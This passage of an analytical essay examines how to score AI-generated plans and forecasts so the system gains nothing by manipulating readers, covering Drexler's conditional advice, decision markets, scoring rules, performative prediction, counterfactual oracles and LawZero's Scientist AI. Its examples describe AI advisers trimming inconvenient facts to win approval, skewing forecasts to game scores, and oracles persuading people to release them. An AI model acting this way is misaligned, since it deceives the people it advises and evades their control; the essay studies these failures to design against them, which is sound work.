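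For the two plans, this could mean fixing acceptance at 50%, the rate for some standard text, for every version the system might write. Candid A and trimmed A then both score 50, and B scores 30. The ranking and the tie between the two versions of A are the same as when the plans are scored by their value if followed.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the limits with an agent that wants an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. An agent with the modified objective takes the long way, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. A planner built on this principle would not mislead a director to get a plan approved, but it might well take advantage of a mistake the director had already made.

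They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore protects people only if influence the system has no incentive to exert is mostly harmless. This may be true of one staffing plan, but it's less clear for a system that writes every plan a hospital reads for ten years. The method is also hard to apply because experiments can't generally measure the required quantity beyond a single step, so a developer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

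### Decoupled designs

A comment under *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a LessWrong review of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on controlling advanced AI, put value if followed in a family of designs that "decouple" action from utility. The comment starts with an ordinary agent, which works out which action would produce the most paperclips and takes it. The decoupled designs break this link in different places:

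- Decoupled AI 1 works out which action would produce the most paperclips if someone carried it out, and prints a description of it.
- Decoupled AI 2 works out which action a person would approve of after hearing a description, and carries it out.
- Decoupled AI 3, known as a counterfactual oracle, works out which prediction would come true if an unlikely event erased it before anyone read it, and prints that prediction.

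As another commenter noticed, the design that prints the best action is Karnofsky's tool, which chooses an action by its value if followed. The design that acts on predicted approval is nearly the opposite, since it takes account of a person's reaction but has no reader who can refuse. Someone else proposed an AI that reaches its goal with little effect on the outside world, and a commenter objected that utility still shapes everything such a system does. Another suggestion was to imagine an Earth without advanced AI, find the most probable way for a small group to cure cancer there, and describe it. Its proposer thought this would be more likely to give a reasonable plan on the first try, presumably because a probable plan is closer than an optimal one to what people would do.

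One objection was that a plan chosen for its value if followed may still happen to persuade its reader. For example, the plan could be to convince the director to remove the AI's restrictions, and it could include the argument to use. This plan would score well because an unrestricted AI would make a great many paperclips. As in the sceptic's paperclip example, the director would go through the first step just by reading the argument.

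This gap seems real but fairly narrow, since it arises only when a plan's steps include words aimed at its reader. The hospital's new rota contains no such words. A developer could also have a fixed program print "persuade the director" and withhold the argument, so that the director could refuse the step without reading the argument.

Another commenter claimed that any decoupled AI "wants" to be coupled, because solutions that affect the world have the highest expected utility. This seems wrong for an AI that scores plans by their value if followed. That rule already assumes that someone carries out the plan, so a plan certain to be ignored scores as well as one certain to be accepted. The claim is more plausible as a prediction about what training might produce when a developer tries to build a system that uses the rule.

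The most serious objection concerns end-to-end training, in which a developer trains one network to turn a question into a printed plan and adjusts it according to a score for the result. A commenter pointed out that this makes it hard to distinguish a system that optimises for a goal and prints its plan from one that optimises the chance that people think it has done so. Both systems print the candid plan and get the same score if the people scoring catch every omission, but the system that aims at appearances scores better if they miss some.

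If the score comes from readers' verdicts, as in training for approval, trimmed A scores 95 and candid A scores 20, so this training selects plans for their value if shown. When the score comes from a simulation of the hospital after the printed steps are followed, the wording doesn't affect it. But a simulation good enough to score any plan is hard to build, while readers' verdicts are easy to collect.

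### Training that ignores consequences

The commenter who raised this problem hoped that self-supervised learning, in which a system learns to predict some parts of its data from others, might keep planning separate from persuasion. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a related idea in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a system that only estimates how probable statements are, given a fixed body of evidence. Its training is consequence-invariant, which means that no version of the system is rewarded or chosen over another because of what its outputs do in the world after deployment. This excludes rewards for good outcomes and less obvious feedback, such as choosing between saved versions by their accuracy in use. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with current frontier models, whose training does reward downstream effects.

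Such a predictor can still forecast how people will react to a text, including its own. It just gains nothing in training from causing the reaction. To argue that it won't steer people by accident, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among possible predictors with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny, because serious harm would take many errors coordinated in the same direction, and that C is small, because nothing in training rewards such coordination. The inequality is a theorem, but the claims that R and C are small are unproved and would need testing on a real system. The paper sets out requirements for a design but doesn't report a finished one. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate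 misuse, or the safety of agents that other people build around the predictor.

The limit on agents matters for plans because a predictor doesn't choose anything. To get a plan from it, a developer has to add a program that generates candidates, runs the predictor on each one and selects one. The predictor could estimate what happens if the hospital moves two nurses, or how likely the director is to agree if the plan puts the night shift on page nine. It can supply every number in both formulas, so the added program determines which one the system maximises.

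Bengio and colleagues want this program to be explicit and open to audit. Their design also uses one prediction about readers, because a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm too much. The guardrail would probably have stopped the false diagnosis. Choosing a plan by its value if followed also avoids that diagnosis, but only because it ignores the patient's reaction. A program that used the same kind of prediction to choose between two wordings would again be maximising value if shown, though an auditor could at least find the line of code responsible.

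## Advice optimised on the condition that it is accepted

A system that chooses plans by how valuable they would be if followed has no incentive to persuade its reader. Drexler made the general case for this in a short section of *Reframing Superintelligence*, his 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The proposal requires little work from a developer because it changes only how plans are scored. But it depends on a claim about probability that is true only in some situations.

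### Drexler's argument

Drexler first grants much of the critics' case. Giving advice may be an action intended to produce results, and advice that the client ignores produces none. A system that optimises its advice for results must therefore also optimise it for acceptance. Drexler expects such a system, at a minimum, to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients accept the policy it ranks highest. The system then poses all the familiar dangers of AI agents, including pursuing a goal in ways nobody intended.

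Drexler's alternative is to optimise advice for the results it would produce given that the client accepts it. He reasons that the expected value of an outcome given an action does not depend on how probable the action is. If the hospital plan saves 76 minutes when the director adopts it, its score is the same whether the chance of adoption is 10% or 90%, so manipulating the director to raise that chance would not improve the score. Drexler did not claim the argument was new.

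The same reasoning applies to the sets of options that Drexler wants planning systems to offer. The system has no stake in which option the director picks, so Drexler expects its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to be as good as its competence allows. A harmful option can still get onto the list if the system misjudges it, and whoever controls the list has some control over the choice. Drexler also warns that developers who compete for users may still end up rewarding advice for its appeal.

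### When acceptance carries information

Drexler's claim about probability assumes that the people who accept the advice are much like the people who refuse it. The score he proposes is an average over those who accept:

E[U | accepted] = total benefit to people who accept / number of people who accept

Wording can change both numbers. If the wording puts off nine people in ten at random, both fall by the same proportion and the average stays the same. But if it mainly puts off the people who would benefit least, the average goes up.

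Suppose a system describes a treatment plan to 100 patients. The plan is worth 90 to each of the 50 who are otherwise healthy and 30 to each of the 50 who are seriously sick. Refusing it is worth 0. If the system describes the plan plainly, everyone accepts it, and the average benefit is (50 × 90 + 50 × 30) / 100 = 60. If the system instead dwells on the long journeys to the clinic, 45 of the sick patients refuse, and the average benefit among the 55 who accept is (50 × 90 + 5 × 30) / 55, or about 84.5.

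| Wording | Who accepts | Average among those who accept | Average over all 100 patients | Value if followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 healthy, 50 sick | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Off-putting | 50 healthy, 5 sick | 84.5 | 46.5 | 60 |

The off-putting description does better on Drexler's score, although 45 patients go without a treatment that would have helped them. A surgeon can raise their success rate in the same way by turning away the frailest patients. Because the score doesn't limit this, a description alarming enough that only one healthy patient accepts would score 90, the highest possible average, but deliver only 0.9 per patient across the whole group.

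Refusing can be good for patients. If the treatment had a value of −30 for the sick patients, the off-putting description would raise the average over all patients from 30 to 43.5. Drexler's score would rise here too, from 30 to about 79. It rises whether the refusals help or hurt, because it leaves out everyone who refuses.

The wording doesn't affect anyone's health, but acceptance depends on both, so wording and health become correlated among the patients who accept. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give conditions that rule this out for forecasts that influence the outcomes they predict. Conditioning on the action people take in response removes the forecast's own influence, provided that all of that influence passes through the action and nothing else affects both the action and the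 outcome. In the treatment example, the second condition fails because health affects both. The first could also fail, for instance if an alarming description made patients too anxious to recover well after they had agreed to the treatment.

Replacing conditioning with intervention repairs the score. The question becomes what would happen if all the patients received the treatment, whoever would have agreed to it:

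E[U | do(treat)] = 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60

Advice optimised on the condition that it is accepted is scored by its value if followed, which is 60 for both descriptions. Drexler's conclusion holds in this case, because the system gains nothing by attracting or deterring patients.

A developer who has data only on patients who accepted can get the same answer by averaging the results separately for healthy and sick patients, then weighting each average by that group's share of all 100 patients. The five sick patients who accepted still show a benefit of 30, so the weighted average is again 60. The method fails if every sick patient refuses, because there are no results to average for that group. It also fails if the five who accepted differ from the other 45 in some way that nobody recorded, such as having family nearby to drive them.

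Drexler may well have meant intervention, since people often use "conditioned on an action" loosely. The difference still matters in practice because the easiest results to collect are from plans that people accepted, and averaging them gives the flawed score. A developer convinced by Drexler's argument who built the most obvious version of it could end up with a system that scores higher by discouraging people with difficult cases from accepting its plans.

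### Markets that forecast decisions

The same gap has caused a long argument about decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. The organiser opens one market for each option, and traders bet on what will happen if the decision-maker chooses that option. The decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast, based on the market prices, and the organiser cancels all bets on the others. Hanson later proposed a form of government based on such markets, which he called futarchy.

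A price in one of these markets is a forecast for the cases in which the decision-maker chooses a particular option, and those cases may be unusual. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, the blogger Anders_H imagines a market on whether the United States will suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton becomes president. In this example, whether Kim Jong-Un still rules North Korea affects both the election and the risk of an attack. The price would therefore mislead voters who relied on it, because it links Clinton's election to attacks that her election would do nothing to cause.

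Another blogger, Dynomight, argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that decision-makers shouldn't rely on conditional probabilities, even flawless ones. They give the chance of one event if you observe another, which can be very different from its chance if you bring the other event about. In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson points out that prices conditional on random decisions avoid the problem. If a coin settles the matter, the choice can't depend on anything that affects the outcome. But this requires someone to be willing to let the coin decide.

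### Experts who gain from a false forecast

A list of options like Drexler's creates another problem, even when the decision has no hidden causes. The director carries out only one option, so only that option's forecasts can be checked against what happens. Researchers have studied how this affects human experts who are paid for their forecasts, and a developer who trains a system on a score is in much the same position as the person paying the expert.

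The usual way to pay a forecaster is with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which an honest forecast earns the most on average. One well-known example, the Brier score, is minus the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a perfect forecast scores 0. Such rules work well for rain, which doesn't depend on the forecast, but they can fail when someone uses the forecast to make a decision.

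The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt to the Brier score. In hospital terms, suppose the new rota has a 50% chance of meeting a waiting-time target, and paying the nearby clinic to stay open late has a 25% chance. The director always picks the option with the higher forecast. If the adviser is honest, the director picks the rota and the adviser's average score is −0.25. If the adviser forecasts only a 20% chance for the rota, the director picks the clinic and the adviser's average score improves to about −0.19. The lie goes undetected because the forecast for the clinic was exactly right and nobody tries the rota.

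The adviser gains because a 25% chance is easier to forecast than a 50% chance. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule (one that doesn't favour some outcomes over others) can guarantee both that the adviser is honest about the best option and that a decision-maker who always takes the best-looking option ends up with it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on how to reward advice written in ordinary language, still treats this as a known limit.

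This weakens Drexler's expectation that only competence would limit the estimates. The way a developer scores a system's forecasts can give the system a stake in which option the director picks, even if it otherwise has none. If the developer rewards accuracy on the plans that hospitals adopt, the system scores higher when hospitals adopt predictable plans, even bad ones.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that the problem also affects markets in which each forecaster is paid for improving on the previous forecast. In their example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests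 in wind and the expert earns nothing, because they didn't improve the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse option, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for the solar correction.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give every forecaster a strict reason to be honest only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being picked. They also show how to set the payment. The decision-maker divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it:

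payment = score for the chosen option / probability of choosing that option

If the company picks wind 5% of the time, a forecast about wind counts 20 times as much when wind is picked. The extra weight offsets the low chance of being picked, so the expert expects to earn as much as if the company tried every option and scored each forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and those less likely to be marked count for more.

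To keep the advice honest, the hospital must sometimes carry out a plan it believes is the worst available. It can make this as rare as it likes, but the rarer it is, the larger the payments on those occasions must be. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. For a machine-learning system, making these occasions very rare would also require very large amounts of training data.

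### Paying for results

Chen and colleagues also consider asking a single expert which option to take and paying the expert a share of the profit. The expert then wants the most profitable option, so the company can follow the recommendation without randomising. This works for any company that wants the highest expected profit, and for companies with some other preferences.

A director would usually want forecasts as well as a recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that if the expert's payment must never give a reason to recommend a worse option, it can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected value. Rewarding honesty about anything else would make predictable options more attractive. In their example, the best action could lead to any of several outcomes with equal probability, while a worse action is certain to lead to a bad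 outcome. An expert paid for accurate probabilities prefers to recommend the worse action because its outcome is easier to predict.

For the hospital plan, a payment can therefore strictly reward an honest estimate of 76 minutes but not an honest report of the probabilities behind it. An expert who expects a 70% chance of saving 100 minutes and a 30% chance of saving 20 would earn just as much by forecasting a different mix with the same average. The director may care a great deal about the 30%, because it is the chance that the reorganisation mostly fails.

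Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment scheme of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose each share pays $1 for every minute the plan saves, and the first share costs $1, the second $2, and so on. An expert who expects to save 76 minutes will keep buying until the price reaches $76. The number of shares bought shows how many minutes the expert expects to save, and owning them gives the expert a reason to recommend the plan that saves the most time.

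When there are several experts, none of them can be allowed to gain if the project does badly, at least when any of them might know something that changes the decision. This is a problem for schemes like Drexler's, in which some AI systems criticise the proposals of others. Rewarding a critic when an adopted plan fails as the critic predicted may seem natural, but it would give the critic a reason to let a bad plan be adopted.

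Shares also bring back Drexler's original problem, because they reward the adviser for results. Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid it by assuming that the decision-maker always follows the recommendation, so the expert doesn't need to win acceptance. But a hospital director can refuse a plan, and a refused plan saves no minutes, so the shares pay nothing. An adviser who owns shares therefore gains by persuading the director. The payment has become a value if shown, with minutes saved as the measure U. If the director also cares about the longer wait at night, which doesn't affect what the shares pay, the adviser has a reason not to mention it.

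### Later extensions

Several researchers have since found ways to get more information from advisers by adding assumptions. Boeken and colleagues combine payment for results with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose the director knows that the expected savings of any two plans differ by at least 10 minutes. A bonus worth less than 10 minutes then never gives the adviser a reason to recommend a worse plan, but it still rewards an honest forecast for the plan the director adopts. This overcomes Oesterheld and Conitzer's limit, though a director who needs advice may not know how much the plans' expected savings differ.

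They also propose removing the reward for predictability. The average Brier score has two parts:

average score = −(forecast − true chance)² − true chance × (1 − true chance)

Only the part of the score that contains the forecast measures error. The rest measures how unpredictable the event is, and it accounts for the whole difference between the adviser's scores of −0.25 and −0.19 in the hospital example. If the director estimates the unpredictable part and removes it, an honest forecast scores 0 for either option, and the adviser has no reason to steer the director's choice. However, the adviser still gains nothing by being accurate about options nobody tries. The estimate also needs at least two results for each option that people do try, which is feasible for a treatment given to thousands of patients but not for a hospital's one-time reorganisation of its emergency department.

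Hudson uses competition between forecasters instead. Each forecaster's reward is their own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. An option that is easier to predict raises everyone's score equally, so the gain cancels out. The director takes the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option with the best one.

Suppose one adviser gives the rota its true 50% and another gives it 20% to steer the director towards the clinic. The director believes the higher figure and picks the rota. The honest adviser's average score is −0.25 and the other's is −0.34, so the honest adviser gains 0.09 and the other loses 0.09. If both advisers say 20%, the director picks the clinic and each gets 0. Either one could then gain 0.09 by telling the truth about the rota.

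Hudson proves that with two or more advisers, this arrangement leads the director to the best option without any randomness, and the advisers are honest about that option. The main proofs assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. In experiments in a toy environment, training on this score made forecasts more accurate and decisions better, and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned.

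These methods assume that an adviser cares about the decision only because it affects the score, but an adviser may also prefer one of the options. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), Boutilier designed payments that keep such an expert honest by compensating them for what they lose from the decision. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026), Lovén and Tarkoma consider an AI system that is scored for accuracy, also gains from approval, and cannot be compensated. They show that the system will exaggerate, and that the person approving its plans can allow for this by setting a higher threshold for approval.

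Suppose the director wants to approve only plans with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 to the system on the scale of the Brier score. Exaggerating by 20 percentage points worsens the system's expected Brier score by 0.2² = 0.04, so it will exaggerate by up to that much to get a plan approved. If the director approves every plan forecast at 60% or more, plans with a true chance of only 40% can get through. Raising the threshold to 80% lets through exactly the plans with a true chance of at least 60%.

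The forecasts are still false, since a plan with a 65% chance of success is given a forecast of 80%. A director who knows about the arrangement can make the right decision but can't rely on the forecast for anything else, such as deciding how many spare beds to keep in case the plan fails. To set the threshold for approval, the director also has to know how much weight the system gives to approval relative to accuracy, and nobody can read that figure directly from a trained network.

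## Forecasts in a plan that change what they forecast

A plan usually includes an estimate of its own chance of success, and people act on that estimate. Suppose the system proposes that the hospital open a walk-in clinic next door with money from local backers. The backers will commit only if the plan gives the clinic at least a 50% chance of success. If they commit, the clinic has a 90% chance. If they don't, the hospital will try to open it on a very small budget, and the chance is 10%.

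A forecast of 70% would be wrong, because the backers would commit and the true chance would be 90%. A forecast of 30% would also be wrong, because they would stay away and the true chance would be 10%. Only forecasts of 90% and 10% are still accurate after the backers read them. Both have an average Brier score of −0.9 × 0.1 = −0.09, so scoring a system on accuracy doesn't favor either one, even though the clinic's chance of success is 80 percentage points higher with the 90% forecast.

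The tie also depends on the exact probabilities. If the clinic had only a 5% chance without backers, failure would be easier to predict than success. A forecast of 5% would then score about −0.05 on average, and the system would score better by announcing it and causing the clinic to fail. Scoring the plan by its value if followed doesn't prevent this kind of influence, because that rule fixes only what the hospital does, and the backers still read the forecast.

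### Forecasts that come true because people read them

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts. In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast that is still correct after people react to it is a fixed point. The clinic has two fixed points, and a system can reach either by ordinary retraining. If its early plans give low chances, clinics succeed 10% of the time, and a system retrained on those records forecasts 10% again. It settles on 90% if the early plans give high chances.

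Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a fixed point from the forecast with the smallest expected error once the forecast's own influence is counted. The two can differ even when there is only one fixed point. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is 70%, plus a fifth of the amount by which the announced chance exceeds 50%. Announcing 75% makes the true chance 75%. Announcing 83% makes it about 77%, so that forecast is wrong by more than six points, but it gets a better average Brier score (−0.183 against −0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

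Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this is the normal case. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the only accurate forecast does not score best. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run rises with the forecast and equals it at three fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. None of these accurate forecasts gets the best Brier score. Announcing a 100% chance makes a run 94.6% likely and scores −0.054 on average, while announcing 10% or 90% scores −0.09. A forecaster that maximised its score would therefore announce that a run was certain, and would largely cause it by doing so.

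For events with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as they like, if the forecast's influence is limited. They prove this is impossible with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and proposed rules that avoid this in a model where the user can audit the expert.

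A good record of accuracy doesn't rule out such influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes while their forecasts remain computationally indistinguishable from the true results. A hospital that compared ten years of 10% forecasts with ten years of failed clinics would find the forecasts accurate.

Some questions have no accurate answer. Boeken and colleagues give the example of forecasting Covid-19 cases. If the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. If it is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and there are many. Either way, the forecast is wrong. They avoid the problem by forecasting few infections with distancing and many without it, which is correct whatever the government does.

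The hospital's plan could do the same by giving the clinic a 90% chance if the backers commit and 10% if they don't. This seems best for most plans, since the backers can see how much their money would improve the clinic's chances. But a single backer also wants to know whether the others will commit, and any public forecast of that can again cause what it predicts.

### An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

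In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) look for designs that would stay safe even if the oracle were extremely capable and wanted to escape human control. They assume that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would always give such an answer.

Their counterfactual oracle removes the reward for doing so. After the oracle answers, a random event decides what happens to the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer for accuracy. The reward is

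reward = I × S(outcome, answer)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by choosing words that would influence a reader. Its best answer is an honest forecast of what would happen if the answer stayed hidden. That forecast has a single correct value, because a hidden answer can't change the outcome.

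Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount if the prediction stayed hidden, or 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit if investors saw it. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. For a company whose fixed amount is 6, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The accurate public forecast would have been 10.5.

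If the answer is hidden, the clinic's backers hear nothing, so the oracle's forecast depends on what they do without one. If they don't commit, the oracle's answer is 10%. The backers then read it and stay away, so it comes true. The oracle had no incentive to produce this result, but the hospital still loses a clinic that a different accurate forecast would have made 90% likely to succeed.

The design would also be demanding for the hospital. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. Likewise, the hospital would have to try to open the clinic without anyone seeing the forecast, and a machine would have to judge the result. If the system hides one answer in a hundred and it takes two years to tell whether a clinic has succeeded, the hospital gets a score for only about one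 plan in a hundred, after a two-year wait. Several questions can share one hidden episode, which helps. But the hospital can't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might anticipate this and predict what happens when people read the second one's answer.

A more basic difficulty is that the method suits forecasts better than plans. If the oracle also writes the steps, nobody can carry them out when its answer is hidden, so there is no result to score. A machine could carry out the hidden steps, but then the system would no longer be plan-only. It is more practical for people or another system to write the plan and for the counterfactual oracle to forecast its results.

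### An oracle limited to a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a list of answers that the designers think could not lead to the oracle's release. In the most extreme version, the list is "yes" and "no". The oracle picks an answer, people act on it, and the oracle gets a reward based on what happens. Each reward must cover only the current answer, because an oracle rewarded over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

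This leaves the oracle no room to write a persuasive message, but its answer can still be self-fulfilling. If the hospital asks whether the clinic will succeed, "yes" brings in the backers and "no" keeps them away. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask, because the oracle's answer determines the outcome it is supposed to describe. The safe questions are those whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

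The oracle can still help people choose among plans they have written themselves. In one example, a funder asks which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. The funder then pays for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The judgement of which project did better can be entirely subjective. A hospital could use this method for small trials on different wards, but it could hardly carry out two different reorganisations of the same emergency department to compare them.

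The low-bandwidth oracle can help people pick a plan, but it is nearly useless for writing one because a long plan contains too much text. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers. A plan with 20 steps and 32 possibilities for each takes 100 bits to specify, so there are more than 10^30 possible plans, too many for anyone to check. Asking for one step at a time doesn't solve this unless people can judge and reward each step before asking for the next. If they can't, steps that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, even if each comes from a different oracle. If they can, a step that is useful only because of later steps will look worthless when it is scored.

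### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues instead use consequence-invariant training to produce a predictor that has no stake in the outcome from the start. The predictor is part of Scientist AI, a design under development at LawZero, a nonprofit that announced the work in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The design also labels training data by its source. A fundraiser's sentence "this clinic is certain to succeed" is recorded as something a particular fundraiser wrote on a particular date. The predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true, which should make it less likely to pick up the fundraiser's habits of persuasion.

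The July 2026 version of the paper treats each published forecast as an intervention, in the same sense as the "do" in the value if followed. The predictor estimates the clinic's chance of success for each forecast the system might announce. The chance is 10% if the system announces 30%, and 90% if it announces 60%. If the announcement were not treated as an intervention, a forecast of 90% would look like evidence that the clinic was sound. The estimates may take into account how an announcement would change what the backers do later, but may not treat it as evidence about the building or the staff. No training signal flows back through the announcement, so each estimate has one correct value given the data.

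A separate program, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a number q that satisfies

q = predicted chance of success if the system announces q

For the clinic, the program finds 10% and 90%, and must choose between them by explicit rules that people can audit. Acceptable rules include measuring accuracy on fixed data and preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of a specified harm. If no number satisfies the equation, the program can publish the one that comes closest. In the Covid example, that forecast would be 50%, which is still off by 50 points, so Boeken and colleagues' separate forecasts would be much more useful to the government.

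Choosing which forecast to announce by predicted harm still involves a value judgment about which harm to avoid. If the harm is patients going without care, the program should announce 90%. If it is local people losing their savings in a failed clinic, 10% is safer, because the backers keep their money. The system therefore still steers the backers, but by a rule that the hospital can read and change.

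The predictor also has to answer the hypothetical questions correctly, which may be the hardest part. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe training questions of this form in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account from LawZero, and trace the idea to Armstrong and O'Rourke. They say that ensuring accurate answers remains an open problem. The hospital sees only the result that follows the forecast it publishes. If every earlier plan announced 10%, the records don't show how backers respond to 90%.

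### What consequence-invariance leaves out

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically. They consider relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all starting probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if no such relabelling changes how it proceeds. A training signal that favoured one future over an equally probable one would fail this test.

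Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance of an upward move, and any chance it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true one. A predictor could use this to drive the number to +10 by announcing a high chance whenever the number is below +10 and a low chance whenever it is above. A predictor that satisfies the invariance can't do this, because any pull towards +10 must come with an equal pull towards −10. But it could still drive the number towards zero, since zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries a situation has, which they don't analyse. A hospital has far fewer obvious symmetries than a coin, so it is hard to say how much the invariance would protect a real plan.

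Bengio and colleagues also say that the property is difficult to test or certify from a system's behaviour, and that they have no finished algorithm for labelling the data. Their argument covers a single predictor, not several that interact. The guardrail checks one output at a time, so many acceptable outputs could still add up to serious harm. It also treats withholding an answer as the safe option, but giving no advice has risks too in an emergency department with a four-hour wait. They leave such cases for separate analysis.

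*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the design, raises two objections. One is the familiar worry that a plan for curing cancer might include building an AI agent to do it. The other is that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, for example that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that this would produce an index of human knowledge rather than a scientist.

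The July version partly answers the objection about causes, because it builds explicit causal models and its data can include the results of other people's experiments. It answers the cancer example less well. The guardrail might withhold the plan, but the paper's guarantee doesn't cover such agents, and an honest forecast that one of them would cure cancer could be a strong reason to build it.

### Answers that are sets

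Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the counterfactual oracle because it falsely assumes that the people who ask for a forecast won't read it, and so describes the wrong world. Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, since that is why people ask for them, and tries only to stop the oracle from choosing among self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig's proposed oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

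The set has to hold up however people use it. A reader told "10% or 90%" may decide to believe only the 90%, so the oracle has to consider how the world would respond to each part of the answer as well as to the whole. If f(C) is the chance of success after readers adopt the set C, the answer must satisfy

C = the set of all values f(C′), where C′ is any part of C

Here C′ can be all of C or empty. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists. To find it, the oracle starts with the chance of success if it says nothing, adds the chances that would result from announcing each part of the set so far, and repeats. This sometimes takes infinitely many steps, so Heitzig also gives a version that rounds the answers and always finishes.

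For the clinic, the result is 10% whether the oracle says nothing or announces 10%, so the process stops at once. The smallest set contains only 10%, which is also the counterfactual oracle's answer. The rule leaves the oracle no discretion, but following it still leads to the clinic's failure.

Heitzig recognises this problem and offers a variant that starts with every self-fulfilling forecast and the answer for silence. For the clinic, this gives 10% and 90%, provided the backers read the pair as "one or the other". That is an honest description of their situation and leaves the decision to them, although each backer still doesn't know what the others will do.

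In Heitzig's example, a founder asks an oracle about a startup's chance of success. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if the oracle gave them, and the chance is 40% if it says nothing. The smallest set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%, and leaves out both optimistic forecasts. The variant gives the full range from 10% to 90%. Any narrower answer would favour some outcomes over others, though a founder could fairly complain that this range gives almost no information.

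Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so someone still has to choose between them, though they can do so once and in advance. He also suggests that a rule of this kind could replace the human-written rules for choosing among fixed points in Scientist AI. But the scaffold publishes a single number, while his rule produces a set. The method also needs an estimate of how people would respond to every possible set, although we can observe their response only to the one that is published. Scientist AI faces the same shortage of evidence, and using sets makes it worse because there are many more possible answers.

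### People who think an AI has predicted their choice

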